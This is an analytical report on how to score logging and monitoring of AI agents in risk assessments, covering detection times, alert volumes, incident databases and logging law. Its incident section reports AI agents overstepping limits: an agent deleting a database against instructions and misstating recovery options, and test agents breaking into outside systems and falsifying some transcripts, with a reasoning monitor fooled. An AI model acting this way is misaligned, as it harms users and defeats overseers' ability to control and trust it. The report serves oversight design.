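The US government has scored the logging of whole agencies. According to PolicyRisk, many agencies could not tell investigators of the SolarWinds hack what had happened on their networks because they lacked adequate logs. In response, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-21-31 in 2021, which set tiers of logging maturity and minimum periods for keeping logs. The Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had not met the logging requirements.

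OMB has since abandoned those tiers. In May 2026 it replaced the old memo with M-26-14, which says the old memo improved agencies' basic capabilities, according to CyberScoop (2026). Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) describes the new approach as more risk-based. Under OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), each agency must write a logging plan that accounts for its own threats and mission, and a revised maturity model measures its progress.

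No results are available yet. Agencies have 90 days from the publication of CISA's guide to submit their plans. GovCIO Media's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security* reports that they must then reach baseline capabilities within 120 days and advanced ones within 320, so the baseline deadline falls in 2027.

A company could use the same minimum periods, which are six months for searchable logs and one year for logs that staff can retrieve. It would need to adapt the required contents more. PubK Group's *Pentagon touts 80M in DOGE cuts but public receipts don't add up* lists user identity, network traffic, privilege changes, infrastructure changes and attack vectors among the main requirements, but an agent's log could include all of these and still omit the forged invoice it read or the person who approved the payment. An agency-wide tier would also be a poor measure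 of visibility into one agent, because an agency with excellent network logs may have no record of what its payment agent does.

### How long detection takes

The newest broad figures on time to detect come from the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the median time between the start of an intrusion and its detection as 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Korean workers who got IT jobs under false pretences. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of investigations, up from 43% in 2024.

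For the payment agent, even 14 days is far too slow, because a harmful payment reaches its maximum loss after 100 hours.

Mandiant (2026) attributes the longer median to a group of attackers who stay hidden for longer, often in network equipment that lacks standard monitoring, so it doesn't necessarily mean that companies have become worse at detection. A SOC could likewise get faster at every type of incident and still report a longer median if it handled more of the difficult ones. Comparing times within each type avoids this problem.

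Poor logs can also make detection look faster than it was. Investigators date the start of an incident from the earliest trace they can find, which may be later than the real start if older logs have been deleted. Microsoft dated the Exchange Online intrusion to 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it may have started earlier, because that date relied on logs kept for the standard 30 days. Kutscher reports intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days, longer than both the common 90-day retention period and the one-year federal minimum. A reviewer should therefore credit a short time to detect only after the company has shown that its logs go back far enough.

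Mandiant's figures cover incidents that somebody discovered and then asked Mandiant to investigate. They describe human intruders in company networks, and a payment agent's mistakes may be easier or harder to notice. The figures give a company reason not to assume it would find a problem within hours, but its own tests are a better source for its score.

Surveys by companies that sell agent monitoring are weaker evidence. The seller profits if the answers are alarming, and people who already worry about the problem may be more likely to respond. Respondents are also usually asked whether their company monitors its agents, which doesn't establish whether anybody would notice a forged invoice. A reviewer may find useful questions in such surveys but shouldn't use them to set a number in a score.

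### More alerts than anyone can read

Even a company with good logs and a good detector may find few harmful actions if it has too few people to read the alerts. In an illustrative case, a large company's agents perform a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful. Its detector flags 90% of the harmful actions in the log and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Analysts can read 200 alerts a day and cannot tell which to read first.

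If the company logs a random 10% of actions, the log contains one harmful action a day on average. The detector raises 0.9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. The analysts can read them all, so they find 0.9 harmful actions a day.

If the company logs everything, the detector raises 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The analysts read 200 of these alerts, about a fifth, and find 1.8 harmful actions a day, only twice as many as they find with a tenth of the visibility.

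| Share of actions logged | Alerts a day | Alerts read | Harmful actions found a day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 50 | 50 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 101 | 101 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 202 | 200 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 505 | 200 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,009 | 200 | 1.8 |

The whole gain comes between 10% and 20%. Up to that point, each extra logged action adds to what the analysts find. Beyond it, the analysts are already reading as many alerts as they can, and about one alert in 112 is correct regardless of how many there are.

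A flat penalty for incomplete logging doesn't fit this pattern. It would penalize the company equally at 5% and 50% logging, although the analysts find four times as many harmful actions at 50%. A straight-line credit doesn't fit either, since it would give full logging ten times as much credit as 10% logging.

The folded-in calculation can also go wrong here. If a reviewer enters 100% for visibility and the detector's 90% for recognition, the formula predicts that the company will detect 90% of harmful actions, but the company actually detects 18%. Recognition has to account for the alerts that nobody reads. With full logging, recognition is 0.9 × 200/1,009, or about 18%.

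Once the company logs everything, there are much better ways to improve detection than further work on the logs:

| Change, with everything logged | Harmful actions found a day |
|---|---:|
| None | 1.8 |
| Analysts read 400 alerts instead of 200 | 3.6 |
| A stricter detector catches only 70%, with 0.02% false alarms | 6.8 |
| A better detector still catches 90%, with 0.01% false alarms | 9.0 |

The stricter detector flags fewer of the harmful actions, but the analysts find nearly four times as many because they no longer waste most of their time on false alarms. They can now read every alert, so the number of harmful actions they find rises in proportion to logging, from 0.9 a day with 10% logging to 9 with full logging. Credit proportional to the share of actions logged would therefore be right for that company.

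Which actions a company logs can matter more than how many it logs. Suppose 7 of the 10 harmful actions are payments to new accounts, and the company logs the riskiest 10% of actions, which include all seven. With the original detector, the analysts get about 106 alerts, read them all and find 6.3 harmful actions a day. That is more than three times what they find when the company logs everything and they read alerts at random. The company could get the same benefit with full logs if it told the analysts to read alerts about payments to new accounts first.

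An AI system could also sort the alerts. If it kept 90% of the correct ones and dismissed 85% of the false ones, about 158 would remain, and the analysts would find 8.1 harmful actions a day. Somebody would have to check the dismissed alerts, particularly if the sorting system can be deceived by the same forged invoice as the agent. According to Zorz, CISA's guide treats the output of such systems as derived data. It recommends that agencies preserve the link to the original record and have people review any action with serious consequences. Analysts can then use the original records to check a sample of dismissed alerts and count how many were correct.

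Unread logs can still help investigators after an incident, which is a reason to keep them, but a reviewer should not count that as faster detection.

To apply this to a real agent, the reviewer needs to know how many alerts are raised each day and how many of them somebody reads. Most security operations centers can supply both numbers. If analysts read every alert, the reviewer should give more credit for better coverage. If alerts go unread, the reviewer should give no extra credit for more logging until the company hires more analysts, improves the detector or finds a better way to choose which alerts to read.

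## Setting the weights from AI incident records

A SOC can show how well one company watches its agents, but that company may see few or no harmful actions in a year. A reviewer deciding how heavily to weight missing visibility might therefore look at incidents elsewhere. Public databases now hold thousands of AI incidents, but poor logging keeps incidents out of them, so the number of recorded incidents that involve poor logging is an unreliable guide to how much weight it should get.

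### What the databases record

Two of the best-known collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), AIID covers alleged harms and near-harms in which an AI system played a part. The OECD counts an event as an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly led to harm. It has a separate category, hazards, for events that could plausibly lead to harm.

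When that paper appeared, AIID held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD uses language models to sort events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, which may explain part of the difference. A reviewer who sets likelihood from raw counts would get very different figures from the two databases.

Neither AIID nor AIAAIC helps much with scoring visibility. The AIID fields listed in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) include a title, a description, the date of the event, the developer, the deployer and the people allegedly harmed. There is no field for who discovered the harm or whether the system kept logs. There is also no field for the date of discovery, so nobody can calculate the time to detect. AIAAIC, a similar repository, has a "media trigger" field, which appears to concern what led to press coverage.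 That may differ from what led somebody to notice the harm.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that AIID and the OECD monitor take their incidents from news articles, and that their data lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. A description might mention logs if a journalist asked about them. Two vehicle collisions could end up in the same category even if the systems failed for different reasons. Two payments on forged invoices would also look alike, even if one company had ignored an alert and the other had kept no records.

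The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies harms by severity, which can help a reviewer estimate how bad an incident was but not how long the harm went unnoticed. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes adding fields for causes as well as severity. A field for causes would be an improvement, but investigators often need logs to establish a cause, so the field might stay empty in the cases that matter here, where logs are missing.

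The counts also depend on who reports incidents. Seven submitters supplied more than 70% of AIID's incidents, and most of the incidents involve systems from American companies. A category's count may rise only because one of the seven became interested in it.

### How CORTEX turns counts into scores

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, used these databases to build a complete scoring framework. They sorted AIID's incidents into 29 groups of weaknesses, such as prompt injection and leaks of personal data. Each group gets a likelihood L from 0 to 5, based on how its number of incidents ranks among the groups, and an impact I of up to 5. The framework combines them as follows:

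U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

Score = 0.35 × U + 0.15 × C + 0.15 × G + 0.10 × T + 0.10 × E + 0.15 × R

Dividing by 25 puts L × I on a scale from 0 to 1. C is the sensitivity of the setting, G the level of regulation, T technical exposure, E exposure to the public, and R residual risk. For a public-facing assistant, Muhammad and colleagues set these five to values that together add 0.4375 to every group's score, and only U differs between groups.

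The group "Lack of Monitoring / Audit Trails" has 12 incidents, which gives it a likelihood of 1. Its impact is 3, the level the framework uses for hallucinations and declining quality. These values give a U of 0.302 and a score of 0.543, which is rated Moderate and ties for fourth-lowest of the 29 groups. Discriminatory outcomes, with 57 incidents, have the highest score, 0.770.

Muhammad and colleagues don't seem to believe this ranking. They call missing monitoring a "latent risk amplifier" and want organisations with weak governance to fix it before they expand or certify their AI systems. Missing monitoring scores low partly because they put each incident in only one group. If a payment agent follows instructions hidden in an invoice and nobody notices for four days, the incident is probably counted under prompt injection and not under monitoring, even though the missing monitoring may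 have caused most of the loss.

Logging also affects every group's score through R, which is lower for systems with effective logging, audit trails and fallbacks. Raising R from 0.4 to 0.7, the ends of its default range, adds 0.15 × 0.3, or 0.045, to the score. Although R is called residual risk, it works as a separate penalty because it adds the same amount whether a weakness is severe or trivial. A change in R can move a group near a boundary into another tier. Six groups score 0.705 with R at 0.6, just inside the High tier, and would drop to Moderate if R were 0.4.

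The monitoring group's likelihood comes from AIID and not from the agent under review, so the quality of an agent's logs changes its score for lack of monitoring only slightly. An agent with excellent logs (R = 0.4) scores 0.513 and one with poor logs (R = 0.7) scores 0.558, and both scores are Moderate. Gaps in traceability can also raise T, which counts the same defect twice, but the full default range of T adds only 0.03.

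A reviewer who wants to borrow CORTEX's numbers should know about several errors:

- **The direction of R:** Muhammad and colleagues report that lowering R from 0.60 to 0.55 often raised the monitoring group's score by 0.02 to 0.03. Under their formula, it lowers the score by 0.0075. They sometimes treat a low R as a sign of weak controls, whereas their tables treat it as a sign of strong ones. A company that followed the text would give its unlogged agents better scores.
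- **Missing incidents:** They describe sorting each of more than 1,200 incidents into a group, but the counts they list add up to 624.
- **Equal counts with different scores:** Model cloning also has 12 incidents and an impact of 3, but its likelihood is 2 and its score is 0.617. Nothing in the counts justifies the difference of 0.074, which is larger than the entire effect of R.

These errors would be easy to correct, but the incidents that never reached AIID are much harder to account for. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge under-reporting, and argue that combining AIID with the MIT and OECD sources reduces the bias of any one dataset. That may help with differences in classification, but AIID and the OECD monitor both rely on the news, so combining them does little to reveal harm that no journalist heard about.

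### Incidents that nobody discovers

Suppose an industry runs 2,000 agents, and a quarter of them keep no logs. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Agents without logs | Agents with logs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of agents | 500 | 1,500 |
| Harmful events in a year | 400 | 600 |
| Share that somebody discovers | 10% | 60% |
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 360 |
| Harmful events per agent | 0.80 | 0.40 |
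| Recorded incidents per agent | 0.08 | 0.24 |

If the events are equally harmful, the unlogged agents cause 40% of the harm but account for 10% of the records. An unlogged agent is twice as dangerous as a logged one but appears a third as dangerous in the records. A reviewer who set weights from these records would reward companies for keeping no logs.

A score based on incident counts would also usually get worse when a company improved its visibility. If the owners of the 500 unlogged agents add logs and start discovering 60% of harmful events, their recorded incidents rise from 40 to 240 when the agents do the same harm as before. Logging would have to prevent 83% of the harmful events to keep the recorded number at 40, and few companies would achieve that in the first year.

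Under-reporting can distort how CORTEX ranks its groups against each other, because some harms are much easier to see than others. A customer insulted by a chatbot knows at once and can post a screenshot, but a payment to the wrong account may be invisible to everyone outside the company and to most people inside it. The ranking would stay the same if AIID were missing an equal share of the incidents in each group, even if that share were half.

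To see how much this could change CORTEX's ranking, suppose that people discover 60% of toxic outputs, the largest group, with 66 recorded incidents, but only 10% of monitoring failures. There would then be 110 toxic outputs and 120 monitoring failures in total. The likelihood of missing monitoring would rise from 1 to 5, giving it a score of 0.730 and moving it from Moderate to High. The result depends heavily on these discovery rates, which are guesses, but nobody has better ones.

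CORTEX's simulation can't reveal the problem, because it varies likelihood by only about 10% in either direction. For the monitoring group, 90% of simulated scores are at or below 0.555, but that figure is reliable only if the count of 12 recorded incidents is nearly right.

A reviewer can correct the counts by dividing each one by its discovery rate. In the industry example, 40 / 0.10 gives the true 400 and 360 / 0.60 gives the true 600. But the discovery rate for unlogged agents is the figure a reviewer is least likely to know. If the reviewer knows only that it is between 5% and 20%, the 40 recorded incidents could represent 200 to 800 harmful events, and the unlogged agents could cause 25% to 57% of the harm.

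A company can sometimes estimate the rate for its own agents by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team checks the payment agent's bank statement against its invoices and finds 30 wrong payments. Another team asks suppliers about the same payments and finds 24, of which 12 were also on the first team's list. The first team found half of what the second team found. If the searches are independent, it probably found about half of all wrong payments, so the total is around 60. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy cases. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations.

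Public counts are still somewhat useful as minimums. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that, because under-reporting is widespread, even a database that counts some incidents too generously gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. A reviewer can therefore use the databases to show that a particular kind of harm happens. But weights depend on how often one kind of harm happens relative to another, and the ratio of two lower bounds may be far too high or far too low.

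### How four agent incidents came to light

Detailed accounts of single incidents are more useful than counts because they often show who noticed the harm and what that person could have done about it. Three of these four incidents happened during tests at organisations that develop or evaluate AI, so they are poor evidence of how often a payment agent goes wrong.

| Incident | Who discovered it | Time to detect | Would better visibility have reduced the harm? |
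|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a database (2025) | The user | Noticed on day 9 of the project | Only by speeding up the recovery |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (2026) | Hugging Face | 5 days at most for Hugging Face, 12 for OpenAI | Acting on earlier alerts would have helped more |
| Anthropic's models break into outside systems (2026) | Anthropic, in stored transcripts | About 7 months in the slowest case | Yes, if somebody had watched live |
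| An agent targets a software project in a UK AI Security Institute test (2026) | The institute's security monitoring | 3 days | Yes, and earlier alerts would have reduced it further |

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the AI coding service Replit. AIID's entry includes The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), which reports that the service deleted a database even though Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin discovered the deletion himself on the ninth day of the project.

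Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback could not restore the data, but he then recovered it by hand. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin had relied on the agent's account of what was possible, and it was wrong. An agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence unless somebody can check it against an independent record.

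A log would not have stopped the deletion, which did its damage at once, though a clear record of the available backups might have shortened the recovery. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones, improve rollbacks and add a planning-only mode. These changes limit what the agent can do or make its mistakes easier to undo, and they would work even if nobody was monitoring the agent. The incident therefore does not justify a heavy penalty for missing logs.

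The incident also shows why a reviewer should be careful with the databases' assessments of harm. The OECD monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which has an AI-generated summary, describes the data loss as permanent, but Fortune reported that Lemkin got the data back. An impact score based on the entry would be too high.

### Warnings that came before the Hugging Face attack

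The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shows how much an incident's apparent cause can depend on when the incident is recorded. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 29 July that OpenAI employees had begun to see signs of the agents' escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. A database entry based on this account would suggest that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to notice anything.

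Four weeks later, a technical report from OpenAI gave a different picture:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a cybersecurity test. Staff investigate and decide not to stop the run. |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to find that agents have taken over an internal software service. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume. |
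| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in. |
| 19 July | A further alert prompts OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in. |

The time to detect depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI took 12 days from the agents' first internet access on 8 July to make the connection with Hugging Face. But agents had already compromised the internal service on 26 June, and the first alert came a day later. Measured from that compromise, detection was fast and the problem was the response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

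More logging would probably have done little to reduce the harm, but the harm might have been much smaller if OpenAI had kept the tests off after 5 July until it understood what the agents were doing. In the folded-in calculation, a reviewer should therefore mark down recognition and response rather than visibility. A flat penalty for missing logs would not have applied to OpenAI.

Hugging Face found the break-in through its own monitoring. A language model sorted the company's security data, and several signals together revealed the attack (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). According to SANS, each early probe was too weak to escalate on its own. The intruders spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

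It isn't clear how much harm this detection prevented. Hugging Face intervened to stop the intrusion, but many of the agents had stopped before that, early on 12 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, could not establish why. They may have stopped for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face's monitoring, so a reviewer who gave the monitoring full credit for ending the attack could overstate its effect.

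The records were more useful for explaining the attack than for stopping it. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to its timeline as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). This was partly luck, because the agents had used an outside machine as a base and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while fighting the intrusion. By matching those logs with its own, Hugging Face worked out which credentials the agents had touched and concluded that they had accessed only five customer datasets.

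The record of 17,600 actions did not establish why the agents attacked. Hugging Face believed they were trying to steal the solutions to their test. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. If METR is right, hiding the solutions would not remove the agents' reason for attacking.

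METR's evidence had defects too. The data lacked a small part of the activity, and agents had made false entries in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though all the falsification METR saw was small in scale. A reviewer who looked only at the share of actions with a record would rate these logs highly. The SOC integrity measure, which compares a log with an independent source, is designed to catch this kind of fault.

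An incident database would count the whole affair as one incident, although about 700 agents took part in the attack. It would also count the deletion of Lemkin's database as one incident. Likelihood scores based on such counts treat the two as equally strong evidence.

### What Anthropic's transcripts could establish

Anthropic found its break-ins in stored transcripts. It found the one from January 2026 only in August, while staff were collecting material for METR. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, perhaps nobody would have learned of that break-in, and Anthropic would have looked safer because the incident was missing from the public record.

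The wider search that followed was far too large for people to do by hand. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, which Anthropic had its model Claude read. An ordinary company with a few thousand payments a year has a much easier task, but it can't assume that examining an agent's stored logs will take little work.

Watching the tests live might have reduced the harm. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If staff had reviewed the tests once a day, a 10-hour run would have had only about a 42% chance of being reviewed while in progress, and that review might have come before the break-in. Reviews every two hours would have given staff several chances to notice a problem during each run.

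Anthropic later tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed one, because it accepted the model's conclusion that the exercise was a simulation. All of these monitors had access to a record, so they would have scored the same on visibility alone.

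These tests are useful evidence for control effectiveness, but they cover only three incidents. Even a monitor that caught all three could have a true detection rate as low as 37%, using the same 95% confidence calculation that gave a lower limit of about 80% for 14 blocked test payments. Anthropic also chose the cases after it knew what had gone wrong, which tends to make monitors look better than they will be at catching the next problem.

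Anthropic's explanation of the causes also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because a faulty setup had connected the tests to the internet and the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, after rerunning parts of the same transcripts with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they had acted recklessly. A weight based on the July explanation would have put too much emphasis on the faulty setup and too little on the models.

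### What reporting laws can add

Public databases depend on journalists and volunteers, but some incident reports are now mandatory. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems posing a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the authorities. These reports can include technical details that never appear in the news, which should make it easier for outside analysts to identify causes. The duty falls on providers, so the reports probably won't record the losses of a company that only uses another firm's payment agent.

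Companies also can't report incidents that nobody has discovered. In the industry example, even if every company complied fully with a reporting duty, there would still be 40 reports about unlogged agents and 360 about logged ones. A reporting requirement does not by itself raise the discovery rate, but a law could raise it by requiring companies to keep logs and examine them.

Investigators ask for much more evidence than a news summary contains. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends activity logs, system details and information about the agent's tools. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to be able to interview staff, rerun the models involved and reproduce their behaviour in similar situations. Most companies couldn't offer all of this for an agent they rent from a vendor, but they can at least keep the logs and write down when each harmful event began, who discovered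 it and when, and whether a usable record existed at the time.

### Weights from a company's own incidents

A company can use those facts to calculate how much harm better visibility would have prevented, which is a better basis for a weight than the number of incidents. Suppose the payment agent made three harmful payments last year, with the usual hourly loss and upper limit. If staff had reviewed a complete log every two hours and recognised the problem, each payment would have cost the company about €4,000.

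| What happened | Actual loss | Loss with working monitoring | Avoidable loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A log entry existed, but nobody read it for 72 hours | €146,000 | €4,000 | €142,000 |
| The bank portal kept no log, and a supplier complained after two weeks | €200,000 | €4,000 | €196,000 |
| Staff read the log after 4 hours and stopped the payment an hour later | €10,000 | €4,000 | €6,000 |

The total loss was €356,000. Missing records account for €196,000 of it, or 55%, and slow reading of existing records accounts for €148,000, or 42%. The remaining €12,000 would have been lost anyway. In a simple count of incidents, the share attributed to missing records would have been one in three. The calculation also shows that the company needs a log for the bank portal and faster reviews everywhere else.

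The figures assume that staff would have recognised every forged invoice. If they recognise only 80%, the expected loss with working monitoring rises from €4,000 to €43,200 for a payment that would otherwise reach the limit, and the avoidable loss falls by the same amount. Three incidents are also too few to set a lasting weight, and the table leaves out payments that nobody has noticed yet.

A company can look for those by taking a random sample of payments from the bank statement and checking each one with the supplier. If it samples 300 of the agent's 10,000 payments and finds no new harmful ones, by the rule of three there could still be up to 100 in the full year, compared with three known incidents. The company should therefore not treat a register with few incidents as proof that its unlogged agents are safe.

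## Writing the scoring rule and testing it

This invented example scores the same agents under both rules to show how they differ. Inherent risk and the final score run from 0 to 100, and control effectiveness is the percentage the agent's owner claims. The separate penalty rule adds 15 points for missing logs. The folded-in rule gives half credit to controls that nobody can see working, so a claimed 50% counts as 25%.

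| Agent | Inherent risk | Claimed control effectiveness | Logs | Score before adjustment | With penalty | Folded in |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 50% | None | 5 | 20 | 7.5 |
| B | 80 | 50% | None | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 70% | Full | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| D | 80 | 0% | None | 80 | 95 | 80 |

Agent A might summarise public documents. The penalty quadruples its score from 5 to 20, twice its inherent risk, which treats missing logs as worse than having no controls. That is only 4 points below Agent C, which could do eight times as much harm before controls. Folding missing visibility into the control rating adds 2.5 points and can never push a score above the inherent risk.

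For Agent B, folding in is the harsher rule. It adds back half of the points that the claimed controls remove, so it adds more than the penalty does when those controls remove more than 30 points. Agent B's controls supposedly remove 40. The harsher result seems fair, because Agent B looks acceptable only if its owner's claims are true.

Agent D has no controls to mark down, so folding in gives it a score of 80 with or without logs. That is a correct forecast of harm if nobody would use the logs. But the 80 may itself be a guess, and a director who sees only the folded-in score can't tell. The penalty doesn't solve this either, because a director would read 95 as a more dangerous agent rather than a less certain estimate.

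Half credit is also a crude way to account for missing logs. Suppose Agent B has a permission check that needs no logs and an alert that can't work without them. If the check removes 37.5% of the harm and the alert removes 20% of the rest, losing the alert raises the score from 40 to 50. If those percentages are swapped, the score rises from 40 to 64, but half credit gives 60 in both cases.

### A minimum requirement

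A company can also make logging a condition of running an agent instead of scoring it. The EU's AI Act takes this approach for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop or sell the systems, to keep the logs. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, and keep any logs under their control for at least six months.

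These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

The amendment, available in the EU's EUR-Lex database, also has exemptions. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for some products if other EU law offers equivalent protection.

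An agent that only pays suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act, so its owner would adopt such a requirement by choice. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* warns that most mid-market companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. To check that the requirement is met, a reviewer could pick a payment from five months ago and ask for its invoice, approval and tool calls by the end of the day.

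Logs can also meet a written requirement and still omit important information. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors doesn't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or from oversight that nobody exercised. Courts don't have to accept this reading, but it is good advice for anyone writing an internal rule. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, since Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August.

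*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) also keeps logging outside the score. It rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and requires controls only for risks above a threshold. In its example of a research agent, 10 of 38 applicable risks pass the threshold and lead to 17 controls. It treats monitoring and traceability as part of a system's design, and the design elements have minimum standards that every agent must meet. Some controls, which it calls "cardinal", are mandatory.

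Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, sets stricter requirements for audit logs as an agent's score rises. The score is a rating of what the agent may do with data (1 for reading, 2 for writing, 3 for both) multiplied by a rating of its independence from people (1 to 3). For an agent that scores 1, somebody reviews the logs by hand. In Huang's example, an agent that scores 9 must have logs that nobody can alter, including a record of its reasoning.

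If a company required logs for all four invented agents, it would have to stop Agents A, B and D. If it required them only for agents with an inherent risk above 40, Agent A could continue. The threshold should use inherent risk rather than residual risk, because otherwise Agent B's owner could avoid the requirement by claiming that its controls are 90% effective. But the requirement doesn't show whether Agent B or Agent D is more urgent, so the company still needs a score.

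### A confidence grade beside the score

A confidence grade describes the evidence behind a score without changing the score. A company might call a score "tested" if somebody other than the owner has checked its main inputs in the past year, "partly tested" if they have checked only some of them, and "claimed" if it rests on the owner's word.

The grade matters only when better evidence could change a decision. Suppose a director must approve any agent that scores above 50. Agent A scores between 5 and 10, depending on whether its controls work, so it stays below the limit either way. Agent D has no controls and scores 80. Agent B scores 40 if its controls work as claimed and 80 if they don't work at all. All three scores would get the grade "claimed", but Agent B is the only one whose approval depends on testing its controls. (If inherent risk is also a guess, the reviewer should repeat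 the check with a range for it.)

A grade needs a consequence, or owners will ignore it. The company could refuse to approve Agent B based on a "claimed" score until somebody tests its controls. But if it has already halved the credit for those controls, it has to avoid penalizing the same gap again. If it scores Agent B at 60 because of missing evidence and then treats every "claimed" agent as one severity band higher, it counts the missing evidence twice, even though the grade adds no points.

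Along with the score, some schemes report a figure that looks like a confidence grade but measures something else. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) rates an agent's action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions of risk in several contexts, and converts the weighted average to a score out of 100. It also calculates how much the ratings vary, to show whether a few of them account for most of the risk. If a reviewer with no logs guesses 0.8 for every rating, the score is 80 and the variation is zero, which a reader could easily mistake for certainty.

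### A detection rating

Engineers have long given detection a place of its own in their risk scores. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways in which a product or process could fail. It rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a 10 for detection means that the failure would probably go unnoticed. The traditional risk priority number multiplies the three:

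risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The detection rating therefore works like the multiplier version of the separate penalty. If the payment agent loses its logs and its detection rating rises from 2 to 10, the priority number becomes five times as high. Moving from 1 to 2 doubles the priority number, while moving from 9 to 10 raises it by only 11%.

The main criticism is that the ratings are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by another rank has no clear meaning. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the odd results. The product ranges from 1 to 1,000 but can take only 120 different values. With severity listed first, ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do ratings of 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24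 to the second.

In practice, very different failures can get the same score, which is a problem. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, compares a life-threatening failure that a company would almost certainly detect (10 × 6 × 2) with a barely noticeable fault that it would almost certainly miss (2 × 6 × 10). Both score 120. Huang's agent score has the same weakness. It gives a 3 both to an agent that only reads data but acts with full autonomy and to one that reads and writes data under close human control.

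Krisper (2021) raises a different objection in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, asking whether a hazard is less severe just because somebody can detect it. For the payment agent, that depends on whether anyone can act in time.

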